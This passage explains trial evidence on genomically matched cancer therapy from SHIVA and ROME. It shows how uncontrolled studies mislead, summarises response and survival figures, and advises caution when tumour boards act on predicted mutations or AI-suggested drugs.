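The trial also showed how studies without a control group can mislead. Such studies often count a matched drug as a success if it controls the cancer for at least 1.3 times as long as the patient's previous treatment did. In SHIVA, 95 patients switched groups when their cancer grew. Of those who switched to a matched drug, 37% met this threshold, compared with 61% of those who switched from a matched drug to their doctor's choice. A study that had followed only the patients switching to a matched drug could have reported the 37% as a benefit of matching.

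The more recent ROME trial, reported in *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors*, had better results. Researchers sequenced both tissue and blood. A molecular tumour board then evaluated 897 patients, 400 of whom were randomly assigned to matched or standard treatment.

| | Matched treatment | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank substantially | 17.5% | 10% |
| Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 3.5 months | 2.8 months |
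| Alive without growth of the cancer at 12 months | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Severe side effects | 40% | 52% |

Matching produced about one extra response for every 13 patients. The median gain was only three weeks, but the figures at 12 months suggest that a minority did much better. Overall survival was similar in the two groups, but 52% crossed over, which could have hidden a real difference.

Even in ROME, more than four in five patients on matched treatment had no substantial response, although sequencing had found the alteration and specialists had reviewed the case. Neither ROME nor SHIVA tested an AI model, but a board that acts on a predicted mutation or a model's suggested drug is relying on weaker evidence than was available for ROME's patients. SHIVA's investigators advised against using targeted drugs outside their approved indications except in a trial. For a match in Tier III or IV,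 a board should look for a trial first. If it can't find one and the patient still wants the drug, the doctor should explain how rarely such matches work, agree with the patient on a date for the first scan, and stop the drug if the cancer has grown.
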